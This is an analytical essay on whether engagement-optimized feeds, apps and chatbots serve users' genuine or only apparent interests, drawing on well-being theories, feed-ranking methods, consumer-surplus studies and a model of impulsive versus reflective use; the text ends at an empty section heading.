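# Do engagement-optimized products serve people's genuine interests or only their apparent ones?

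## Apparent interests, genuine interests and products built to hold attention

Social media feeds, video apps, companion apps and many chatbots are engagement-optimized products. Engagement means measured use, such as time spent, clicks, messages sent and session length. A company optimizes for engagement when it chooses content, features or a model's behaviour because they raise those numbers. People disagree about whether the numbers also track what is good for the user, and about what "good for" means.

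A person's apparent interest is what they seem to want, judged by what they do or approve of in the moment. Their genuine interest is whatever in fact makes their life go better. For example, a woman picks up her phone at eleven at night to answer one message, but the app opens on a funny video and another follows. At each swipe she would rather see the next clip than stop. At midnight she puts the phone down, annoyed, and wishes she had gone to bed. Judging by what she did, she wanted to watch every one of those videos. Her regret is some evidence that watching them wasn't in her genuine interest, though people do sometimes regret things that did them good.

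Regret of this kind can be measured, at least roughly. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 Android users, most of them undergraduates, for a week and collected their regret ratings after 1,445 social media sessions. An unbroken hour was rare, and the median session lasted 1.4 minutes. Overshooting, or spending more time than intended, had about twice the association with regret that duration had when each was modeled separately (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one model, duration fell to 0.18 and overshooting barely changed. The sample is small, and participants reported the overshoot after the session, so a person already annoyed with herself may have remembered a shorter intention. Still, the pattern fits an earlier study cited in the paper, which covered 86,402 app sessions and found that duration predicted neither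 how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt.

### Three accounts of a person's good

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* groups theories of well-being into three families, and each distinguishes apparent from genuine interests differently.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, longer and more intense pleasures count for more. To judge the hour of scrolling, a hedonist would add up how the woman felt while watching, subtract her irritation at midnight and tiredness the next day, and compare the total with how she would have felt had she gone to sleep. For a hedonist, the right way to look for harm is therefore to record people's moods during and after use and compare them with the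 moods of similar people who did something else. Regret matters only as one more unpleasant feeling, so if the woman loved the hour and regretted it for ten seconds, it probably did her good.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they lie plugged in and believe it is all real. Many people think life in the machine would be bad however pleasant it felt. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable.

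Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. The view owes much of its standing to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices by assuming that choices reveal preferences. On the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach, the woman gained from every swipe because each one gave her what she wanted.

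Two examples show why few philosophers think that satisfying any desire a person happens to have serves that person's interests. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure, only a strong desire for more every morning and suffering if the desire goes unmet. Someone who started taking it would satisfy that desire every day for life, but hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to start. Parfit's example applies directly to products that may create the desires they satisfy.

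The usual solution is to count only informed desires. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, the best life for someone is the one they would want if they knew all the relevant non-evaluative facts. James Griffin objected that he might want caviar if he fully knew its taste, but giving it to him now, with his palate untrained, would not benefit him. Railton avoids this problem by asking what a fully informed version of the person would want for their actual, uninformed self. But Heathwood points out that the informed self might despise the uninformed one and wish it ill, and that the definition becomes circular if we stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the person.

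Heathwood also offers a reply that relies on the man's existing desires rather than those of an idealized self. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desire not to be ill, so it is bad for him overall. The same could be true of the scroller, who wanted the next clip but also wanted to sleep. Either way, the evidence to look for is evidence of considered preferences, meaning what people want on reflection, when informed and not acting on impulse. This includes the limits people set for themselves in advance, what they say the next day, and whether they go back to their old habits after trying life without the product.

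Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. On this view, evidence that a product harms its users would be that it leads them to see friends less, read less or leave work unfinished. A user could be harmed without feeling bad or wanting to stop. Critics call the view elitist because its proponents seem to be telling people what is good for them whether they like it or not. One compromise is a hybrid view, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it.

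These accounts can disagree about a single user. Suppose a retired man watches short videos for four hours every evening. He enjoys them, knows how he spends his time and would choose the same again, but he has let his friendships lapse. By the informed-desire test he is doing well. A hedonist would agree, unless he would have enjoyed his friends' company more. On most objective lists he has lost something important. Now suppose reminders from a language app keep a student going through months of lessons that she dislikes and would, on reflection, have skipped, and she learns to speak Spanish. The app has benefited her by most objective lists, but not by the informed-desire test.

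Whether these products serve people's genuine interests does not determine what anyone may do about them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with people who live differently.

### How a feed is ranked

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in putting together a feed. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks a manageable set of candidates from a pool that can run to billions, scores each candidate for the particular user, and finally adjusts the order, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen.

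To score each candidate, machine-learning models first predict how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching, mostly from past behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* summarises this as predicting from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, last updated in June 2026, lists ten of the predictions behind the company's short-video feed. Seven concern starting, continuing or finishing viewing, including how long a person will watch a video and whether they will move on to another afterwards. One is the chance of a like, and the other two are the chances of complaints, either hiding a video or asking to see less of its kind.

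The platform then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

The weights reflect how much the company values a share compared with a like or a minute of viewing, and a negative weight lowers an item's score if a complaint is likely. The item with the highest score appears first. Twitter published a formula of this type in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes this as a first for a major social media platform. The site, now called X, released newer code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a large neural network has replaced the hand-built features, but the system still ranks posts by the probability of engagement.

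Companies adjust their products through A/B tests, randomized comparisons of two versions on real users. If the new version raises the chosen metrics, the company keeps it and starts the next test from there. Tests usually run for one to two weeks before launch, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The method does increase use. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

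The length of a test can change which version of a product performs better. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was growing. Facebook removed several quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that looks at longer-term results therefore has some reason to avoid holding attention with clickbait or trashy videos. But both companies were still measuring how much people used the product, only over a longer period.

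Even if companies' real goals are revenue and returning customers, they have a practical reason to rank by engagement. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, it gives them feedback on every post. This yields far more data than any survey. The institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

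Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this abundance skews what the models learn. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than reflective judgments, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will favour them. The feed then shows more of what provokes these reactions, and they become the next round of training data. Lerman's paper is a theoretical synthesis rather than a new experiment, and one of the workshop's findings points in the opposite direction. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to do more than effortless ones for long-term retention (the share of users still using a product after a set period). How much feeds favour impulse therefore depends on the weights and on how far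 ahead the company plans.

Chatbots have no stock of posts to rank, so their developers tune the model itself. People compare or rate the chatbot's answers, or users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company trains a second model to predict those ratings. The predictions serve as a reward signal in training, which makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that score highly. Developers may combine several such signals, and they can A/B test the finished model much as they would a feed.

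### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a platform is choosing between two videos. People watch video A for 40 seconds on average, and when asked the next day, 30% say they are glad they saw it. People watch video B for 25 seconds on average, and 80% say they are glad they saw it.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Viewers who endorse it next day | 30% | 80% |
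| Total watch time per 1,000 viewers | 11.1 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Endorsements per 1,000 viewers | 300 | 800 |

A ranker trained on watch time puts A first. By that measure the ranking is correct, since A holds people longer, and an A/B test that counted minutes would confirm it. The data won't show that 500 more people would have been glad to see B unless somebody asks them.

Suppose the platform does ask, learns to predict the answers, and adds them to the score with a weight of *w* seconds per endorsement. A scores 40 + 0.3*w* and B scores 25 + 0.8*w*. B ranks first only when 0.5*w* is greater than 15, which means the company has to value one endorsement at more than 30 seconds of viewing. The company can't determine from the behavioural data whether it should do that.

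Whether B is better for the viewers is a separate question. If their endorsement the next day shows what they want on reflection, an informed-desire theorist has good reason to favour B. A hedonist would want to know how each video felt to watch, and might prefer A.

### Four kinds of proxy

Watch time in the example is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. Proxies for user benefit fall roughly into four groups.

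| Proxy | Typical measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Watch time, clicks, session length, retention | Counts impulse and habit as wanting |
| In-the-moment approval | Likes, thumbs-up ratings, a survey straight after a video | Misses later costs and second thoughts |
| Considered preference | Next-day endorsement, regret ratings, limits set in advance | Scarce, and sensitive to how and when someone asks |
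| Reported well-being | Surveys of mood, loneliness or life satisfaction | Moves little, and for many reasons besides the product |

The labels that companies use do not always match these groups. Meta concedes in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that watch time and likes can miss what it calls people's "true interests". Of the videos that its older rules marked as matching a user's interests, only 48.3% were ones that users themselves rated as a match. But Meta asked users in the middle of the feed how well a video "matches your interests", so their answers measure in-the-moment approval. This goes further than watch time but falls well short of asking whether the evening was well spent. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms aim for "long-term user value", which is closer to considered preference because they define it by users' deliberative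 and forward-looking preferences and their aspirations.

Companies have tried measuring reported well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By convention, even 0.2 is small. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after a major change to the company's feed. The workshop's participants warned against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being, because a test that compares two ranking formulas doesn't measure the effect of the whole product. But a product team can seldom use well-being scores to tell whether a ranking change helped people.

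The table has no row for the goods on an objective list. Some platforms score videos for informativeness or reliability regardless of who is watching, which is a little like an objective-list approach. An app can record little of a user's friendships and learning, so researchers have to measure them separately.

People in this debate hold three views of how use relates to benefit. The first is that use shows benefit, because adults who keep returning to a product when they could do something else are getting something worth their time. The second is that people use these products more than they themselves want to, because habit and momentary impulse override their considered preferences, a conflict that economists model as one person with divided preferences. The third is that people trap one another, because each has reason to stay on a platform while everyone else is there, even if most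 would be happier if nobody had joined.

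## The view that use shows benefit

People who think use shows benefit start from facts such as Facebook's nearly three billion monthly users, any of whom could leave without paying anything. They argue that a user knows how her evenings go, which friends she hears from and what else she could be doing, while a researcher or regulator knows almost none of this. If she keeps coming back when she could read, sleep or ring a friend, the simplest explanation is that she gets something worth her time.

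The argument from revealed preference holds that people's continued use of a product shows that it benefits them. The argument is stronger for years of use than for one evening, because someone who has used an app for a decade has had thousands of chances to find out what it does for her. It requires only that users know their own lives better than whoever would overrule them and that they correct at least their larger mistakes over time, so they don't have to be perfectly rational.

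Use alone can't show how large the benefit is, since an hour on an app might be worth five cents to one person and twenty dollars to another. Economists have therefore tried to estimate how much free products are worth to their users in dollars.

### Pricing a free product

Consumer surplus is the gap between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would have paid $100 for shoes that cost $70 has a surplus of $30. When a product is free, its entire value to the user is surplus, and none of that value appears in gross domestic product (GDP). Asking people what they would pay for Facebook works badly, because they are used to getting it free and may name a low figure in protest. Economists instead ask for the smallest payment people would accept to give it up, known as their willingness to accept.

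Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum between $1 and $1,000. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median user required $48.49 to give up Facebook for the month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap, so the fall may be noise.

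The same researchers also asked Americans online about losing whole categories of service for a year. Nobody received any money this time.

| Category | Median price to go without for a year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

Advocates for the technology industry, such as ITIF in *How Digital Services Boost Consumer Welfare* (2023), quote these figures as the value that users place on free services. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on an economics blog, calls the figure for search engines hard to believe. The study itself gives good reason for doubt. When the researchers had people rank losses, a year without any search engine ranked as less bad than earning $1,000 less.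 The two methods agreed closely on the order of the services (a correlation of 0.91), so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar amounts. In that ranking, social media comes well below search, email and maps, which people mostly open to get something done.

*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), a larger study co-written by Meta employees, asked 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries about giving up Facebook for a month in return for money, and again carried out some of their choices. The median amount users required was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. About a fifth would give it up for $5, while about a quarter turned down $100.

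The most useful result for judging engagement compares light and heavy Facebook users. The third of users who spent the least time on Facebook valued it at a median of $19.72 a month. The third who spent the most time valued it at a median of $40.61, about twice as much, though they used it for nearly thirteen times as many hours. If value had risen in proportion to time, the heavy users would have asked for about $250. Because the comparison is between different people, it doesn't show how much an extra hour benefits any one of them. But it suggests that time spent is a poor measure of benefit, even if we judge benefit by people's own choices.

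Estimates for chatbots are newer and rougher. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all chatbots for a month in return for sums between $1 and $500. The choices were hypothetical. The median valuation was about $11, but a minority of users valued chatbots highly enough to raise the mean to $124.50. An update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total American consumer surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $172 billion in March. The growth came from new users, and individual valuations fell slightly.

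### From a median to a total

For Facebook, the 13-country study gets from a survey answer to a national total with one multiplication:

total surplus per year = median monthly valuation × monthly users × 12

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a total value of $246 billion a year for the 13 countries, including $137 billion for the United States. For each country, they multiply the median monthly valuation by 12 and then by the number of users. A country with 10 million monthly users and a median valuation of $31 a month, for example, would have a value of $372 per user and $3.72 billion in total each year.

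The sum rests on several assumptions:

- **The median user can stand in for the average one.** A true total adds up everyone's valuation, so it needs the mean. The chatbot study does use the mean: $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 gives $172 billion. With the median, the same survey would give about $16 billion. Nobody should compare the published totals for Facebook and chatbots without allowing for this.
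- **A year is worth twelve months.** In the 2019 experiments, people wanted 4.5 times as much to give up Facebook for a month as for a week, so this is roughly right and may be a little low.
- **A dollar means the same to everyone.** The Romanian who would leave for $11 may be getting as much out of Facebook as the Norwegian who wants $57.
- **Everyone else stays.** Each person names a price for leaving alone, which may differ from what she would want if her friends were leaving too.
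- **The price a person names reflects what is good for her.** A desire theorist can accept this more easily than a hedonist or an objective-list theorist, who would want evidence besides the price.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the last assumption can fail. They write that valuations may reflect "irrational choices that are not in the consumers' genuine self-interest", and add that GDP has the same flaw, since people also buy things that do them no good. This is a fair defence of publishing consumer surplus alongside GDP, but it gives no reason to think the choices are sound.

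Even if all five assumptions held, the total would only measure the value of having Facebook compared with not having it. We couldn't tell from it whether ranking posts by engagement makes Facebook better or worse. Similarly, a tenant might need a large payment to leave a flat even though its boiler is broken.

### Who decides which preference is the real one?

Some of the best arguments for this view don't depend on dollar figures. They start from an anti-paternalist doubt about whether anyone else is entitled to say what a person really wants when her choices look foolish or inconsistent.

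Drawing on behavioural economics, the study of how people depart from textbook rationality, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Their stated aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". When someone's actual choices conflict, they look to what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is close to a considered preference.

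Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that psychology does not support the method's assumption that a human being is a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. On this assumption, removing the distortions should reveal the true preferences. But nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent.

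They illustrate this with an example set in a cafeteria. Joe takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. The manager has read Sunstein and Thaler and wants to put the one Joe truly prefers there. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has perfect information, intelligence, attention and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may still not settle which dessert is better, all things considered. If they don't, he is left with Joe's inclination to take what is in front of him, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by acting on it. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the manager to find.

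In a field experiment they cite, workers chose a snack that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, than just after lunch. Their choices were inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake. Similarly, someone may want the next video at eleven at night and wish the next morning that she had gone to bed. Calling her morning preference the considered one already favors it over the other. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, goes further and suggests that people's sense of what matters in life may also shift with the moment.

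Defenders of purification reply that they can do without the inner agent. Thoma (2020) discusses how welfare economics might keep its anti-paternalist ideal. As Sugden reports it, she proposes starting from a person's current interests and asking what sound, well-informed reasoning would conclude from them. Sugden replies that those interests may be as unstable as the choices. A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. That avoids the inner agent, but if the evening and morning preferences clash, requiring them to fit together doesn't by itself determine which should give way.

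Infante and colleagues acknowledge limits to their critique. They call it a mistake when a household buys identical energy on a more expensive tariff. They also allow that a model of two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, and Sugden makes an exception for failures of self-control. The critique is therefore a defence of the choices of someone who wants each clip as it comes and regrets it later, but a much weaker one for someone who keeps swiping while telling herself to stop.

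### The opportunity criterion

If welfare economists can't rely on consistent preferences, they need some other standard. Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, proposes one based on what people are able to choose. He argues that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. If one arrangement offers her everything another does and something more, it is better for her by this criterion, whatever she picks.

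He later gives the analogy of a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can see that a larger pension is better without deciding whether she will spend it on a world cruise, on care if she develops dementia, or on a bequest for stray dogs. Similarly, a person might want access to both late-night videos and an app blocker without knowing which she will use.

According to Sugden, Sunstein objects that voluntary exchange can't justify itself, because what matters most is the kind of life people are able to have. Sugden replies that he is advising citizens on what to ask of their institutions, not offering a theory of what ultimately matters, and that for this purpose opportunity comes before welfare. The two also disagree about what people want. Sugden (2016) argues that "as judged by themselves" has two meanings in the nudge literature, a broad one that no longer rules out paternalism and a narrow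 one that covers few real cases. Sunstein (2018), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, treats the question as empirical and says that, in at least one sense, people in many countries do want nudges towards healthy lifestyles.

Sugden's reply gives a reason to keep engagement-optimized products available, but he doesn't claim that what people choose is good for them, so his argument can't establish that use shows benefit.

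The critique of purification also casts doubt on the surplus estimates. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who were given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. They see no way to tell which figure is correct. Asking Facebook users how much money they would accept to give it up puts them in the position of the students who already had a mug. A defender who says that people's choices don't reflect a stable preference can't also treat $31 a month as a measurement of one.

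### Regret, blockers and habit

The most common objection to this view is that people say they regret the time they spend. Defenders reply that regret is also a passing state, no more authoritative than the wish to see another clip, and that people know they are supposed to disapprove of screens. Thaler and Sunstein pointed to New Year's resolutions as evidence of what people really want, since people vow to drink less and hardly ever to drink more. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* reports that judgements favouring spontaneity were about as frequent and as strong as those favouring self-control. If that holds for phones, we can't assume that the more restrained preference is the truer one.

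The suggestion that people report regret mostly to sound respectable is less convincing. If they did, they should report it especially after long sessions, whether planned or not. Yet Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was much more closely related to staying longer than planned than to the length of the session.

App blockers raise a difficulty that defenders can't attribute to mood. If choices reveal preferences, installing a blocker reveals one too, and some people even pay for limits on their own use. A defender can reply that the system is working, since people who want to use a product less can install a blocker and everyone else has evidently chosen not to. This reply doesn't settle what a user prefers when she sets a limit at breakfast and overrides it at eleven at night. Her two choices conflict, and revealed preference has no rule for ranking them. Sugden doesn't need to rank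 them, since he can welcome her having both options, but his criterion still fits her case awkwardly because an effective blocker works by removing an option.

The dollar valuations can also mistake dependence for benefit. Someone hooked on Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but causes suffering when withheld, would demand a high price to go a month without it, and an economist would record that price as surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention lock-in and harms that users don't fully appreciate. But their Facebook valuations vary in ways that real usefulness would explain. People with more friends on the site asked for more, and people who also used Instagram or YouTube, and so had alternatives, asked for less. Heavier users also asked for more, though habit would explain that equally well. People tend to ask for less after a break from Facebook, which suggests that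 habit, or misjudgement of life without it, accounts for part of the price.

The price people put on a product also partly reflects what they would lose by leaving while others stay. In a European laboratory study, students wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook and nothing for Twitter. In interviews, they said they used WhatsApp to arrange their lives with family, friends and classmates. A defender of this view can fairly say that keeping in touch benefits each student, given that the others are on WhatsApp. But this doesn't show that the group gains €536 per person from WhatsApp's existence, because without it they might all have been using something else.

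### What would count against the view

National trends are a weak test of whether use brings benefit. According to *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, daily use among people aged 13 to 34 rose from 4% of the population in 2008 to 70% in 2019, while life satisfaction stayed roughly level. This is slight evidence against large gains, but other changes in those years could easily have hidden a benefit worth a few hundred dollars a year.

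The revealed-preference argument assumes that users know what they would give up by quitting a product and what they would get instead, so choices made by people who have experienced both would tell us more. The argument would be much weaker if people who stopped for some weeks felt better, then either chose to stay away or asked for far less money to do so. It would also be weaker if most users accepted a free, effective limit on their use and kept it after trying it, or if most of them preferred a world in which nobody had the product.

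Researchers could test engagement optimization by comparing how much users value two versions of the same product. Facebook has already made this comparison for advertising by keeping ads out of some users' feeds for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in the payment that users with and without ads would accept to leave Facebook. Its sample of 53,166 participants was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 10%. The same design would work for ranking. If a feed tuned for engagement increased the time people spent but left their valuations unchanged, the extra time would be worth nothing by their own estimate. If their valuations fell, the tuning would have made the product worse for them.

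None of these results would refute the opportunity criterion, which is not a prediction about how people fare. Evidence against a product on Sugden's terms would have to show that the product narrows people's options, for instance by making an account hard to close or preventing users from taking their contacts elsewhere.

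## The view that people use these products more than they want to

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, made a slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention" and sent it to about ten colleagues. He argued that a small number of designers shape how millions of people spend their attention, and should take more care in doing so. In Stanford eCorner's *Questioning What You Do* (2024), Harris recalls that 150 people had the slides open at once the next morning and 450 later that day. People told Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about them in three separate meetings. Harris wanted his colleagues to ask what it would mean for a product such as email to benefit people's lives, a question usage figures don't answer.

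Harris left Google in 2016 to work on Time Well Spent, a non-profit campaign for products that respect users' attention. In his 2017 Stanford eCorner talk, *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, he argued that what a company is beholden to reveals its true goals, and that Facebook and Google are beholden to attention whatever their mission statements say. He told PBS that YouTube, Facebook and others were in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", since each loses whatever attention its rivals capture. According to Deutsche Telekom's biography of him, Facebook took up the campaign's slogan in January 2018, and Apple and Google announced screen-time features that May. Harris later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which continued the campaign. TechTarget's *Confronting big tech's role in digital addiction and digital wellness* reports that he still thought companies had little financial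 incentive to change.

The "time well spent" critique is mostly a claim about considered preferences, meaning what users themselves would choose if they stopped to think. Harris can therefore make it without a theory of the good life, and the charge of elitism that objective-list theorists face has less force against him.

The campaign's best-known evidence was a survey run with Moment, an iPhone app that logs screen time. Moment asked its users whether they were happy with the time they had spent in particular apps. Meditation apps such as Calm and Headspace did well, while Grindr, Candy Crush and Facebook were among the apps that left the most people unhappy. Users who were unhappy with an app had typically spent longer in it than those who were happy.

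This is weak evidence that the apps made anyone unhappy. People who install a screen-time tracker are often already worried about their phones, and Moment's users could see how many minutes they had spent, which may have prompted the regret. People's moods also affect which apps they open and for how long. Someone may open a dating app because he is lonely, and stay longer when he is lonelier. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how users would have felt without the app. At most it shows that some heavy users of an app disapprove of their own use.

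### How the criticized features work

Critics focus on four features. With infinite scroll, new posts load as the user nears the bottom of the page, so she never reaches a natural place to stop. With autoplay, the next video starts unless the user stops it. Variable rewards come unpredictably, like a slot machine's payoffs, and the chance of getting one on the next try keeps people trying. Harris told PBS that Twitter's count of new notifications works this way, because the number appears after a moment's delay, which builds anticipation. Finally, notifications on the phone's screen bring people back to an app when they were doing something else.

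All four features reduce how often a person decides to start or continue, which can keep people using a product longer than they want but can also be convenient. Someone cooking with both hands busy may be glad that the next song plays by itself. To show that autoplay harms her, a critic has to show that she wouldn't have wanted the extra songs, which can't be inferred from how much she listened.

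### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping somebody would take it away. The host means well but has mistaken her behaviour for her preferences. The paper's model likewise assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from greed.

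The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who together view a stream of items such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she is still interested.
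- *q* is the chance that she is still interested after each item, so she has a chance of 1 − *q* of being done.
- *W* is what she would gain in the same time by doing something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item. This phase lasts on average 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *q*) items. In the second phase she is done, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of one extra item is *p*, of a second *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items on average. She gains nothing from these and loses *W* on each. Putting the phases together gives:

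expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user can foresee how her sessions tend to go. If her expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.9. She then wants ten items on average, and each is worth twice as much to her as the alternative. Now let the platform make its content more moreish and change nothing else:

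| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A platform that measures session length would count every step down the table as an improvement. If *p* rises any further, she quits, and her session length drops from 20 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users. They also prove that when only *p* can vary, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility, because the platform keeps raising *p* until she is indifferent between using the app and never opening it.

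### Why session length misleads a well-meaning platform

Now suppose the platform instead leaves *p* at zero but finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95. The average session again grows from 10 items to 20, but this time her utility also rises from 10 to 20. In an A/B test that recorded session length, this change would look the same as the one that reduced her utility to zero. A larger test wouldn't help, because session length doesn't show why she stayed.

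Session length can be a misleading measure of how much a user benefits, even when the impulsive self plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may get less from a long series of videos than from one short one. If *q* rises to 0.95 while *v* falls from 2 to 1.4, she watches 20 items instead of 10 and her utility drops from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is more moreish, or it keeps her interested for longer while giving her less value per item, or both.

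They find that engagement is sometimes a good guide. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing session length comes close to maximizing utility. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Moreish content isn't always harmful either, because what grabs people is often also what they enjoy on reflection. Suppose that *v* starts at 2 and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*, with the other numbers as before. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, engagement rises and utility climbs from 10 to 11. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising but utility falls. A platform maximizing session length would raise *p* to about 0.93, where sessions average nearly 24 items and utility is zero.

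Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of content it has. It can survey users after sessions and compare their satisfaction with how long they stayed. When *p* is greater than *q*, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and when *q* is greater, it eventually rises. The platform can also count how many people open the app, since longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that people are staying away to protect themselves. Or it can interrupt the feed to suggest a break and see who leaves.

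Breaks show how much the right design depends on the content. In the model, a break is an item with little value that lets the reflective self regain control. The user in the third row of the table has a *p* of 0.9. If one item in ten is replaced with a break that has no value or appeal and doesn't use up her interest, her session shrinks from 19 items to about 15, and her utility rises from 1 to about 4.6. For a user with no impulse problem, the same breaks lower utility from 10 to about 8.9.

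Giving users more choice can also backfire. In an extension of the model, the user picks her next video from several previews, any of which may tempt the impulsive self. If each of five previews has a 20% chance of tempting it, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A longer menu therefore offers the reflective self better options but makes it less likely that the reflective self will do the choosing.

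In this model, people who expect to lose on balance from using the product stay away, so the critique can be right about overuse while the product still benefits everyone who uses it. But this depends on users judging their own weakness correctly. If a person thinks her *p* is 0.9 when it is really 0.95, she expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 9. It also depends on the reflective self deciding when to start. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that videos embedded in other sites take that decision away, and a notification that opens straight onto a video could do the same.

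The model leaves out habit by assuming that watching today has no effect on how much the user wants to watch tomorrow. All the numbers above are invented, so they show that session length can mislead but not how often it does.

### How much use is unwanted

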